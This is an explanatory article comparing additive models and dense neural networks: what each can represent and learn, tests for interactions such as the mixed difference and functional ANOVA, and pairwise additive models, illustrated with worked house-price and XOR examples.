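# Additive models and dense neural networks: what each can represent, what each can learn, and what this means for interpretability

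## What dense networks and additive models compute

Additive models and dense neural networks are two families of functions fitted to data to predict one quantity from several others. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves. A dense neural network mixes all its inputs together, usually several times, before it produces an answer. Dense networks can express more than additive models but are harder to inspect. This tradeoff matters most in fields like medicine, lending and criminal justice, where somebody may have to explain or defend a prediction.

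Dense networks and additive models are both used for supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples whose answers are known. An estate agent, for instance, might have records of past sales that give each house's floor area (x₁), age (x₂), distance from the city centre (x₃) and sale price (y). Learning means choosing a function F(x₁, x₂, x₃) from some family so that its outputs are close to the recorded prices, in the hope that they will also be close for houses that have not sold yet.

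### The two formulas

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, write a dense network with one hidden layer as a weighted sum of m units. For the three inputs here, and with a constant c added, that is

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + wⱼ₃x₃ + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Training adjusts the numbers a, b, c and w, while the activation function σ stays fixed. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, max{0, z}, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. A network is "dense" if every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. Dense networks are also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs.

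The additive model for the same houses is

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃).

E[y] is the expected price of a house with those inputs, and each f is a shape function, a curve that depends on only one input. The link function g is a fixed transformation between the sum and the prediction. For prices, g can leave the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a house sells within a month, the prediction is a probability p, which must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of curves can take any value. Modelers therefore usually set the sum equal to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and recover p with the logistic function. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, chose this form for survival after breast cancer surgery partly because it leaves the curves unrestricted. By convention, each curve averages zero over the data. Otherwise, one could raise one curve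 by 10 and lower another by 10 without changing any prediction.

The difference between the formulas shows up as soon as two inputs matter jointly. Take four invented houses, with prices in thousands:

| | Edge of town | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 250 | 400 |

Let s be 1 for a large house and 0 for a small one, and let t be 1 in the centre and 0 at the edge. A dense network with three ReLU units reproduces the table exactly: 200 + 50·max{0, s} + 50·max{0, t} + 100·max{0, s + t − 1}. The last term adds 100 only when the house is both large and central. No additive model can reproduce the table. The additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 175, 275, 275 and 375, which is wrong by 25 for every house. It adds 100 for a large house in either location, but the true difference is 50 at the edge and 150 in the centre. Statisticians call this dependence of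 one input's effect on another input an interaction. Pairwise additive models and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, both covered later, relax the additive form to allow interactions.

Additive models are easy to interpret because an analyst can plot each variable's curve alone. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) points out that the nature of one variable's effect does not depend on the values of the others. In a model with a link function, this is true of the sum but not of the final prediction. With a logit link, for example, going from 100 to 110 square metres shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the values of the other variables, but that shift changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0.99.

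### What training adjusts

To compare candidate functions, we need a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recorded answers. For prices, the standard loss is the mean squared error, the average of (y − F(x))² over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026) note in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* that neural networks typically use a stochastic version, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

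Gradient descent starts from random weights, because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different networks.

A model's parameter count is how many adjustable numbers it has. A network with three inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units has 321 parameters, five for each unit (three weights, b and a) plus the constant.

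### Three ways to fit an additive model

The additive formula leaves open what kind of curve each f is and how to find it. The oldest of the three main methods is backfitting, which Hastie and Tibshirani took over from earlier work by Friedman and Stuetzle. It estimates one curve at a time while holding the others still. Six more invented houses are enough to follow it, with size and age as the only inputs:

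| House | Size | Age | Price | Price minus average | Minus first size curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | new | 400 | 90 | 18 |
| B | large | new | 400 | 90 | 18 |
| C | large | old | 346 | 36 | −36 |
| D | small | new | 274 | −36 | 36 |
| E | small | old | 220 | −90 | −18 |
| F | small | old | 220 | −90 | −18 |

1. Set the constant to the average price, 310, and set both curves to zero.
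2. Subtract the constant from every price. Average the remainders over the large houses, which gives 72, and over the small ones, which gives −72. Those two values are the first size curve.
3. Subtract the size curve as well. The new remainders, in the last column, are the partial residuals for age. Their average is 24 over the new houses and −24 over the old ones, and that is the first age curve. One cycle is complete.
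4. Go back to size. Discard its curve and rebuild it from the prices minus the constant and the age curve. The values are now 64 and −64, and the age curve after them becomes 26.7 and −26.7.

With further cycles, the values approach 63 for size and 27 for age, which together reproduce all six prices. The first size curve was too steep because most of the large houses here are also new, so it included part of the effect of newness. Buja and colleagues found the same problem in real measurements when they predicted ozone concentration from three atmospheric variables. Two of these, the height and temperature of the inversion base, were negatively correlated, and the curve for height fitted alone looked quite different from the one fitted jointly with temperature. They deliberately entered height first, and backfitting needed some iterations to correct the height curve.

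For a continuous input such as floor area, a smoother replaces the group averages. The curve's height at 100 square metres is roughly the average remainder among houses of about that size. The main reason to use an additive model is that it smooths along one input at a time, where each house has plenty of near neighbours. Hastie and Tibshirani point out that a house has hardly any near neighbours when many inputs are compared at once, so an average over "similar" houses has to include houses that are quite different.

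The cycles stop when the squared error no longer falls. Buja and colleagues identified the procedure as the Gauss–Seidel method, a standard way of solving a system of linear equations block by block. They proved that it converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic smoothing splines. Much current software instead fits all the spline curves at once by maximising a likelihood with a penalty for wiggliness. A heavy enough penalty reduces a curve to a straight line.

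The second method, boosting, builds a model by adding small pieces, each fitted to the errors that remain. Friedman (2001) set out the general scheme in *Greedy Function Approximation*. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, adapted it to additive models by cycling through the inputs and fitting each piece to one input only. Their pseudo-code for boosting differs from backfitting in one line, which adds the new piece to the old curve instead of replacing the curve. The pieces are small decision trees. For example, a tree with one split might output one number for houses below 120 square metres and another for larger houses. Hundreds of such trees add up to a curve made of steps, which can follow sudden jumps in the data.

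This is the basis of the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the EBM as part of a software library of that name, describes training that cycles through the inputs with a learning rate so low that their order does not matter. Smaller steps reduce the effect of order. In the six-house example, the first size curve in backfitting is 72 if size goes first and 56 if age does. If each step adds only a tenth of the fitted value, the two orders give 7.2 and 7.04. This matters in practice because boosting normally stops early. Lou and colleagues, for instance, chose the number of rounds by monitoring the error on held-out data.

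EBM trees are very shallow. The default is two leaves, and so one split, according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, and Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a typical depth of one or two in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. Since each input has at most a few hundred bins, a finished curve is effectively a lookup table. Predicting a price takes one lookup per input and some addition.

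The third method trains all the curves at once by gradient descent. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Additive Models*, make each shape function a small neural network with a single input, add up the outputs and adjust every weight together. With one hidden layer per subnetwork, the neural additive model (NAM) is

g(E[y]) = β + Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ σ(wᵢⱼxᵢ + bᵢⱼ).

This is the dense formula with each hidden unit's weights set to zero on all inputs but one. A dense network with as many units can therefore represent any function that such a NAM can, but the four houses show that the converse fails. Having more parameters does not remove this limitation. Agarwal and colleagues used one design with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units for each input, which comes to 6,400 parameters per curve and 19,201 for three inputs. A dense network with the same layers and three inputs has 6,529. The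 NAM has about three times as many parameters and still cannot express a premium for large houses in the centre.

A NAM's curves can still be quite irregular. For California house prices, its curve for longitude jumps sharply around San Francisco and Los Angeles.

### The universal approximation theorem

The universal approximation theorem shows that dense networks, unlike additive models, can approximate any continuous function of bounded inputs. Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer and a continuous S-shaped activation. For any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some such network F satisfies |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every point x. In 1993, Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous activation gives this result if and only if it is not a polynomial.

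With one input, units that switch from 0 to 1 at chosen points add up to a staircase, and a fine enough staircase stays within ε of the curve. If the curve never rises or falls faster than C per unit of x, then C/ε units, rounded up, are enough. For example, 200 units are enough for a slope of at most 20 and a tolerance of 0.1.

The theorem puts no limit on m, though. One simple construction for d inputs, which Mukherjee and Talukdar describe, divides the input space into cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)^d units. With δ = 0.1, that is about a thousand units for three inputs and ten billion for ten. Some functions need far fewer. In 1993 Barron identified a class of functions for which the average squared error falls at least as fast as 1/m, but not every continuous function belongs to it.

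The theorem does not cover training either. Cybenko's proof is by contradiction, so it establishes that suitable weights exist without showing how to find them. It also starts from a known f, whereas an estate agent has only a finite list of sales. Mukherjee and Talukdar therefore set aside optimisation and generalisation to new data as separate subjects.

### Representing, learning and reading

Comparing additive models with dense networks means asking whether some setting of the model's parameters represents the function, whether training will find that setting from the available data, and whether a person can interpret the result. Evidence on one of these questions is not evidence on another, though people often treat it that way.

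Agarwal and colleagues describe a function that a network could represent but did not learn. They took 100 evenly spaced values of a single input, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels at each value. The task was only to fit these 10,000 points, including the jumps in probability between neighboring values. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network with 1,024 ReLU units had learned a fairly smooth curve that missed the jumps. The network was large enough to fit them, since the failure disappeared when each descent step used all the data instead of a small batch. The failure also largely disappeared with hidden units whose effective weight is e^w, so that a small change in w makes the slope much steeper. Agarwal and colleagues say these units make jumpy functions easier to learn but don't expand what a network can express.

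A model can also be easy to read without being accurate. An additive model of the four houses has two curves that anyone can read in seconds, but the effect it gives for size is wrong both at the edge of town and in the centre.

When inputs depend on each other, an additive model's plots may not show which inputs affect the outcome, even if the model fits well. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depends directly on three variables, X₁, X₅ and X₆. They made X₅ almost a copy of the square of another variable, X₃. A NAM given the three true causes had a root mean squared error of 0.528 on test data, and one given X₃ in place of X₅ had an error of 0.539. The difference was about as large as the variation between random seeds. Each model's plots describe that model exactly, but the first set shows an effect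 for X₅ and the second shows one for X₃ instead. Hastie and Tibshirani noted in 1986 that the best additive fit is unique as a sum, but that more than one set of curves can add up to it when the inputs depend on each other. They thought this mattered less if the purpose was prediction.

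## Which functions are sums of single-variable functions

In the four-house table, the premium for a large house is 100 higher in the centre than at the edge of town. That gap is the table's mixed difference. For any function f of two inputs, pick two values of the first, a and a′, and two of the second, b and b′. The mixed difference is

f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′).

The mixed difference measures how much the effect of moving the first input from a′ to a changes when the second input moves from b′ to b. In a sum of two single-variable functions, the effect is the same at b and at b′, so the mixed difference is zero. Conversely, if every mixed difference is zero and every combination of input values is possible, the function is a sum of single-variable functions.

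### The test and its proof

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proves this for any number of inputs. Take two points, x and c, and swap only their i-th coordinates, as if two houses exchanged ages and kept everything else. Write x[cᵢ] for x with its i-th coordinate replaced by cᵢ, and c[xᵢ] for the reverse. The mixed difference for input i is

Qᵢ(x, c) = f(x) − f(x[cᵢ]) − f(c[xᵢ]) + f(c).

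If f is additive, every curve value in this expression occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so Qᵢ = 0. For the other direction, suppose that Qᵢ is always zero and keep c as a fixed reference point. Rearranging gives

f(x) = f(x[cᵢ]) + {f(c[xᵢ]) − f(c)}.

Replacing xᵢ by cᵢ therefore changes f by an amount that depends on xᵢ alone. Replace the first coordinate of x in this way, then the second, and so on. After d steps x has become c, and

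f(x) = f(c) + Σᵢ {f(c[xᵢ]) − f(c)},

which is a constant plus one function of each input.

Each curve in this formula is a slice through f, with all the other inputs held at their reference values. If the reference is the small house at the edge of town, the formula predicts a price of 300 for the large central house: 200 for the reference house, plus 50 for size and 50 for the centre. The large central house actually costs 400, and the error of 100 is the mixed difference.

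The theorem requires a product domain, where each allowed value of an input can occur with all allowed values of the others, because the proof uses points that mix coordinates of x and c, and the domain must contain them. Suppose a city has flats only in districts 1 and 2, terraces only in 2 and 3, and villas only in 3 and 1. No two types share two districts, so there is no mixed difference to compute and any six prices pass the test. Yet an additive model can fit the prices only if flat₁ − flat₂ + terrace₂ − terrace₃ + villa₃ − villa₁ = 0, where flat₁ is the price of a flat in district 1, and so on.

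On a product domain, simple functions can be tested in one line. For x₁ + x₂², the test gives (a + b²) − (a + b′²) − (a′ + b²) + (a′ + b′²) = 0, so the function is additive even though it is curved. For x₁x₂, it gives (a − a′)(b − b′), which is nonzero whenever both inputs change, so x₁x₂ is not additive. The mixed difference of (x₁ + x₂)² is twice that of x₁x₂, because the expanded square contains the term 2x₁x₂ and its other terms are additive.

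With binary inputs there is only one rectangle to check:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | | 1 | −1 | −2 |

None of the three is additive. If the four combinations are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error is off by a quarter of the mixed difference on each combination. That is 25 for the houses, 0.25 for AND and OR, and 0.5 for XOR. For XOR, the best additive prediction is 0.5 everywhere. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) gives the same result for linear regression. Additive and linear models are equivalent here because a straight line can fit any function of a single binary input. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input gives an exact formula for XOR, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, whose last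 coefficient is the mixed difference.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) points out that AND and OR are each a multiple of XOR plus single-input effects. AND equals (x₁ + x₂ − XOR)/2, and OR equals (x₁ + x₂ + XOR)/2. Interactions between two binary inputs can differ only in sign and size.

### Why second derivatives fail for ReLU networks

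For smooth functions, it seems more convenient to check the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂. If it is zero everywhere, the two inputs do not interact, because the mixed difference is the integral of this derivative over the rectangle. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines an interaction as a nonzero average squared mixed derivative, and uses finite differences for categorical inputs.

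The derivative test finds no interactions in a ReLU network. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the second derivatives of a flat piece are zero. For example, the network that reproduced the house table contains the term 100·max{0, s + t − 1}. This term's mixed derivative is zero on both sides of the line s + t = 1 and does not exist on the line, but its mixed difference between the corners of the unit square is 100. The whole interaction lies in the crease, where a randomly chosen point almost never falls.

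Averaging the second derivative over many nearby points still gives zero, because it is zero at each of them. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows. For the house network, the mixed derivative on the line s + t = 1 is then 25β, so the reported strength there depends on the choice of β. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) instead average the network's output over a Gaussian cloud of nearby points and differentiate the average. They tested both methods on a network trained to memorise a function with a different interaction strength in each of four quadrants: 5, 3, 12 and −10. At the point where the quadrants meet, their estimate was close to the average of the four strengths, 2.5, at almost every level of smoothing, while the SoftPlus estimate reached 2.5 only in a narrow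 range of levels.

The mixed difference needs no smoothing and takes four evaluations of the network. It includes the effect of any crease between the corners. Di Cecco can therefore also use it as a training penalty. But a mixed difference of zero on a single rectangle is weak evidence that a function is additive. For s and t between 0 and 0.4, the term above is zero at all four corners, so its mixed difference is also zero.

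### What a threshold can rescue

Often a model needs only a yes-or-no output. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) defines an additive classifier as a step function applied to the additive sum, so the output is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Such a classifier can represent AND. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 equals 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and is negative in the other three cases. Changing the constant to −0.5 gives OR.

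XOR remains out of reach. A classifier with constant β and curves f₁ and f₂ would have to satisfy

- β + f₁(0) + f₂(0) < 0
- β + f₁(1) + f₂(1) < 0
- β + f₁(0) + f₂(1) ≥ 0
- β + f₁(1) + f₂(0) ≥ 0

Adding the first two gives 2β + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1) < 0. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is ≥ 0. No curves, however jagged, can meet both conditions. The argument uses only two values of each input, so it also shows that an additive model can't represent any function of continuous inputs that has an XOR pattern at the corners of some axis-aligned rectangle.

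The contradiction depends on the step function never decreasing. XOR is 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ = 1, so an outer function that rises and then falls could represent it. A dense network can build such a function from two ReLU units, as max{0, x₁ + x₂} − 2·max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1}, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows of the table.

### Changing the scale of the outcome

A step function changes the outcome's scale in an extreme way, but milder changes can also create or remove interactions. The product of two positive inputs is not additive, but its logarithm is, since log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. An additive model with a logarithmic link function therefore represents the product exactly. Taking the logarithm can also create an interaction, as it does for the additive function x₁ + x₂. When each input changes from 1 to 2, the mixed difference of log(x₁ + x₂) is log 4 − 2·log 3 + log 2, or about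 −0.12.

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, simulates 1,000 observations of y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + noise). The product term is statistically significant in a regression for y but not in one for log y, where its coefficient is −0.018 with a standard error of 0.031.

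In genetics too, whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale of measurement. If a genetic variant makes people 1% taller, it adds more centimetres to men than to women, because men are taller on average. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested for such interactions in about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health records. The tests used polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants. For height in centimetres, the interaction between score and sex had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹. For the logarithm of height, the p-value was 0.09. Across 32 traits, 188 interactions with sex were significant on the default scale. Taking the logarithm made 23% of them non-significant. By a more generous count, 46% became non-significant under at least one of the power transformations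 tried. Losing significance does not prove that an interaction is exactly zero. For testosterone, the interactions with sex mostly stayed significant at every power.

No increasing transformation can remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. If a treatment helps men and harms women on average, it does so on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes. XOR has this kind of interaction, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1. So does the product x₁x₂ when the inputs can be negative. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of single-variable functions only when the inputs are positive.

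The house prices contain no reversal. Taking logarithms does not remove their interaction, because a large house costs 25% more than a small one at the edge and 60% more in the centre. Any scale that spaces 200, 250 and 400 equally does remove it, for instance one that assigns them the values 0, 1 and 2. However, people may not want to explain prices on such a scale.

A single scale also has to work for the whole function. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) reports that additive models fit several equations from physics much worse than a flexible tree model, whose R² (the share of variance explained) was close to 1. Many physics equations multiply a few variables together, and taking a logarithm turns a product of positive quantities into a sum. Friedman and Popescu built a harder artificial target with a product of three positive factors, a further interaction between x₄ and x₅, a curve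 in x₆ and the linear term −2.5(x₇ − x₈). A logarithm would make the first product additive if it stood alone, but x₇ and x₈ are already additive on the original scale, and any curved scale would make them interact. Their model with interactions recovered this target with a relative error of 0.18, compared with 0.43 for a version restricted to single-input effects.

### Changing the coordinates

The choice of inputs matters as much as the scale of the outcome. Suppose a house stands x kilometres east and y kilometres north of the city centre. Its squared distance from the centre, x² + y², is additive. Now describe the same position by u = x + 2y and v = y. Since x = u − 2v, the squared distance becomes

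(u − 2v)² + v² = u² − 4uv + 5v²,

and its mixed difference is −4(u − u′)(v − v′). The house has not moved, but its squared distance is no longer a sum of curves in the recorded inputs.

The new axes are not perpendicular. If we only rotated the map, the squared distance would stay additive, because it is the sum of two squares in any pair of perpendicular axes. A rotation can change whether other functions are additive. For example, u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ are rotated axes, apart from their scale and the sign of v, and in them the product x₁x₂ becomes (u² − v²)/4, which is additive. An additive model uses only the columns in its data table, so it can represent the area of a room exactly if the table records the sum and difference of length and width, but not if it records only length and width. A dense network's first layer can compute u and v from x₁ and x₂.

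### How much of a function is additive

The mixed-difference test only separates functions that are exactly additive from those that are not. A modeller usually also wants to know how much an additive model would miss. When the inputs are independent, the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to Hoeffding in 1948, answers this. It splits a function into a constant, single-input terms, pair terms and so on. For two inputs, with E for the average, the terms are

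- f₀ = E[f]
- f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀, and likewise f₂(x₂)
- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

Each further term is the average of f for given values of some set of inputs, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of that set. These terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of f (Owen and Prieur, 2016, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*). The best additive approximation in squared error is the sum of the constant and the single-input terms, and its mean squared error is the total variance of the remaining terms.

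Without such a rule, the split between single-input and joint terms is arbitrary. Lengerich and colleagues give the example of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. The first form seems to contain two single-input effects and an interaction, and the second only an interaction. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) repeats another version from Lengerich and colleagues, −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2), in which the effect of x₁ appears to be negative. The ANOVA removes this ambiguity by requiring each term to average zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, only the original form meets this requirement, and its interaction accounts for a third of the variance.

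Take the product x₁x₂ with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each input has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The average of the product is 1/4. For a given x₁, the average is x₁/2, so

- f₁ = (x₁ − 1/2)/2, with variance 1/48, and f₂ is the same in x₂
- f₁₂ = (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), with variance 1/144

The two single-input terms together have a variance of 6/144, out of a total of 7/144. The best additive model, x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, therefore explains 6/7 of the variance (about 86%). But it is wrong by 1/4 at every corner of the square, and at (0, 0) it predicts −1/4, although the product is never negative on the square.

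With both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the average of x₁x₂ for any given x₁ is zero, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel. The same holds for any given x₂, so both single-input terms are zero, and the best additive model is the constant 0, which explains none of the variance. If both inputs instead lie between 10 and 11, as the sides of a large hall might in metres, the best additive model explains more than 99.9% of the variance. In general, for two independent inputs with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interaction's share of the variance is 1/(1 + 2μ²/σ²). The share depends on the range of the inputs, even though the formula x₁x₂ and its mixed difference, (a − a′)(b − b′), are the same in all three cases.

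Parity is the extreme case. The parity of k bits is whether an odd number of them equal 1, and for k = 2 it is XOR. Suppose the bits are independent and fair, and code the answer as +1 for even and −1 for odd. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so averaging over one unknown bit gives zero. Every ANOVA term with fewer than k inputs is therefore zero. For ten bits, a model with arbitrary functions of every group of nine inputs would still explain none of the variance. Every function of the k bits is a weighted sum of the parities of their subsets.

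Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that fair, independent bits are uncommon in real data. If each of two independent bits equals 1 with probability 0.9, the best sum of single-variable functions explains 78% of the variance of XOR. Most cases are (1, 1), where XOR is 0, and nearly all the others have exactly one zero, where XOR is 1. The number of zeros therefore equals XOR except at (0, 0), which makes up 1% of cases.

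A claim that a function "needs interactions" must therefore specify the scale of the outcome and the coordinates of the inputs. A claim about how much an additive model would lose by omitting interactions must also specify the input distribution. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point about fitted models, whose effects have meaning only together with a distribution of the data.

### When the inputs are correlated

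Real inputs are rarely independent. Large houses have more rooms, and old houses cluster near the centre. When inputs are correlated, the averaging formulas above can produce an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. Owen and Prieur apply them to a weighted sum of two normally distributed inputs with correlation ρ. For x₁ + x₂ and ρ = 0.5, the single-input terms are 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂, because each includes part of the other input's contribution. A "pair term" of −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ then cancels the excess.

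The usual fix, from Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007), requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. With this rule, x₁ + x₂ again has no pair term. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting terms explicitly for continuous inputs that lie in a box and have a joint density between two positive bounds. These conditions make the split unique. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness under milder conditions, which mainly exclude inputs that are exact functions of one another.

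The repair does not restore the clean division of variance. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that all the terms are uncorrelated only if the inputs are independent. In the example, each input has a variance of 1, but x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3, because one unit comes from x₁, one from x₂, and one from their covariance, which belongs to neither. Owen and Prieur warn that if the covariance is negative, an input that affects the outcome can receive a negative importance score, below that of an input with no effect.

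Correlation also changes how much an additive model can explain. Return to x₁x₂, now with two normally distributed inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The best additive fit is

ρ + (ρ/(1 + ρ²))·(x₁² + x₂² − 2),

and it explains 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)² of the variance. The share is zero for independent inputs, 64% for ρ = 0.5 and 99% for ρ = 0.9. When two inputs are nearly equal, their product is nearly a square, and a square is a curve in one input. XOR does not benefit in this way. Two fair bits can be correlated to any degree short of perfectly, and the best additive prediction of their XOR is still a constant.

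An analyst who sees only data can therefore mistake a curve for an interaction, or the reverse. Matuschek and Kliegl (2015), in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, simulated 5,000 responses equal to x² plus noise, and a second input z = x/2 + u/2 that did not affect the responses. They then fitted a model with x, z and the product xz. The product's coefficient was 0.955, fifteen times its standard error, because xz = x²/2 + xu/2 contains the x² term that the model omits.

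Matuschek and Kliegl found the same ambiguity in survey data on how many years of education 7,748 children expected to complete. The mother's and father's education were correlated at about 0.67. In a model with straight-line effects, the interaction between the parents' education was positive and highly significant. With squared terms for each parent, it was negative and still significant. With flexible curves, it disappeared. Adding squared terms is enough only if the inputs depend on each other linearly. Matuschek and Kliegl conclude that statistics alone cannot resolve such cases, and that doing so requires an experiment that makes the inputs independent.

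Friedman and Popescu warn that flexible models, even highly accurate ones, can also contain large interactions that the true relationship lacks if some inputs are nearly collinear. Their remedy for tree models is to favour repeated splits on the same variable, so that a second, correlated variable enters a rule only when it clearly improves the fit. Closely related inputs also make the single-input curves ambiguous, a problem known as concurvity.

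The mixed difference does not depend on how often each combination of inputs occurs, so correlation between inputs does not affect the test for a known function on a product domain. In practice, the test has to use a particular set of points. Di Cecco draws pairs of real data points, and notes that a network can pass the test on these pairs and still have interactions in regions without data. Swapping a coordinate can also create unrealistic cases. If a villa and a studio flat exchange floor areas, two of the four corners are a villa the size of a studio and a studio the size of a villa, and the network's outputs there are extrapolations.

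In the extreme case, some combinations of inputs never occur. Owen and Prieur consider two binary inputs that take only the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). On these three points XOR equals x₁ + x₂, so it is exactly additive. It also equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, since the product is always zero. The two formulas fit any data from these points equally well, but at (1, 1) the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0. Ferrere and colleagues show that the decomposition is no longer unique when categorical inputs have such gaps, and they prefer the version with the fewest and simplest interactions.

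## Adding pairs of inputs and weighted sums of inputs

An additive model of the four houses misses every price by 25 because it has no term for the extra premium on large central houses. Adding functions of two inputs, such as size and location, can capture that premium. So can applying single-variable functions to weighted sums of the inputs.

### Choosing and fitting pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed the pairwise additive model, or GA2M:

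g(E[y]) = β + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the last sum covers only selected pairs. An analyst can draw each pair function as a heat map, with one input along each axis and colour for the height. One pair function of size and location is enough to reproduce the house prices exactly.

The model has to select pairs because their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. With d inputs there are d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 inputs, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that neural additive models with a network for every pair could not run on more than about 100 inputs, even with 80 GB of graphics memory. Their version fixes the number of pairs in advance and learns which inputs to put in them. Including every pair would also make the model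 impractical to interpret, since 100 inputs would mean reading 4,950 heat maps.

Lou and colleagues rank the candidates with a screening method called FAST, which avoids fitting any surfaces:

1. Fit an additive model and compute its residuals, the errors that remain.
2. For a given pair, cut the range of each input once. The two cuts divide the plane into four quadrants. Predict the average residual in each quadrant and compute the squared error that is left.
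3. Repeat this for every combination of cuts and keep the lowest error as the pair's score.

In the house example, the residuals are 25 for the small house at the edge, −25 for the small house in the centre, −25 for the large house at the edge and 25 for the large house in the centre. One cut on size and one on location put each house in its own quadrant, and the squared error falls from 2,500 to zero. If size and location did not interact, the average residual in each quadrant would be near zero and the cuts would barely reduce the error.

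FAST is quick because it computes the sum for one quadrant and then finds the other three by subtraction, using running totals for each input. Each new combination of cuts therefore takes a few operations, however large the dataset. In a test with 10,000 points, ten inputs and 11 interacting pairs, Lou and colleagues needed about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the additive model. The most accurate rival method took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the 11 pairs at the top but placed the last one below a pair that did not interact. Screening gets much harder with more inputs. With 100 inputs, FAST needed at least a million examples to reach an average precision above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting one.

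After screening, Lou and colleagues freeze the single-input curves and fit the chosen pairs to the residuals by boosting. Standard decision trees work badly for this because they choose one cut at a time. No cut on a single input reduces the error at this stage, so the first cut would be close to random. Lou and colleagues instead choose three cuts together: one on the first input, and a separate cut on the second input for each side of the first cut. Explainable boosting machines with pairs also fit the single-input curves first and then the pairs.

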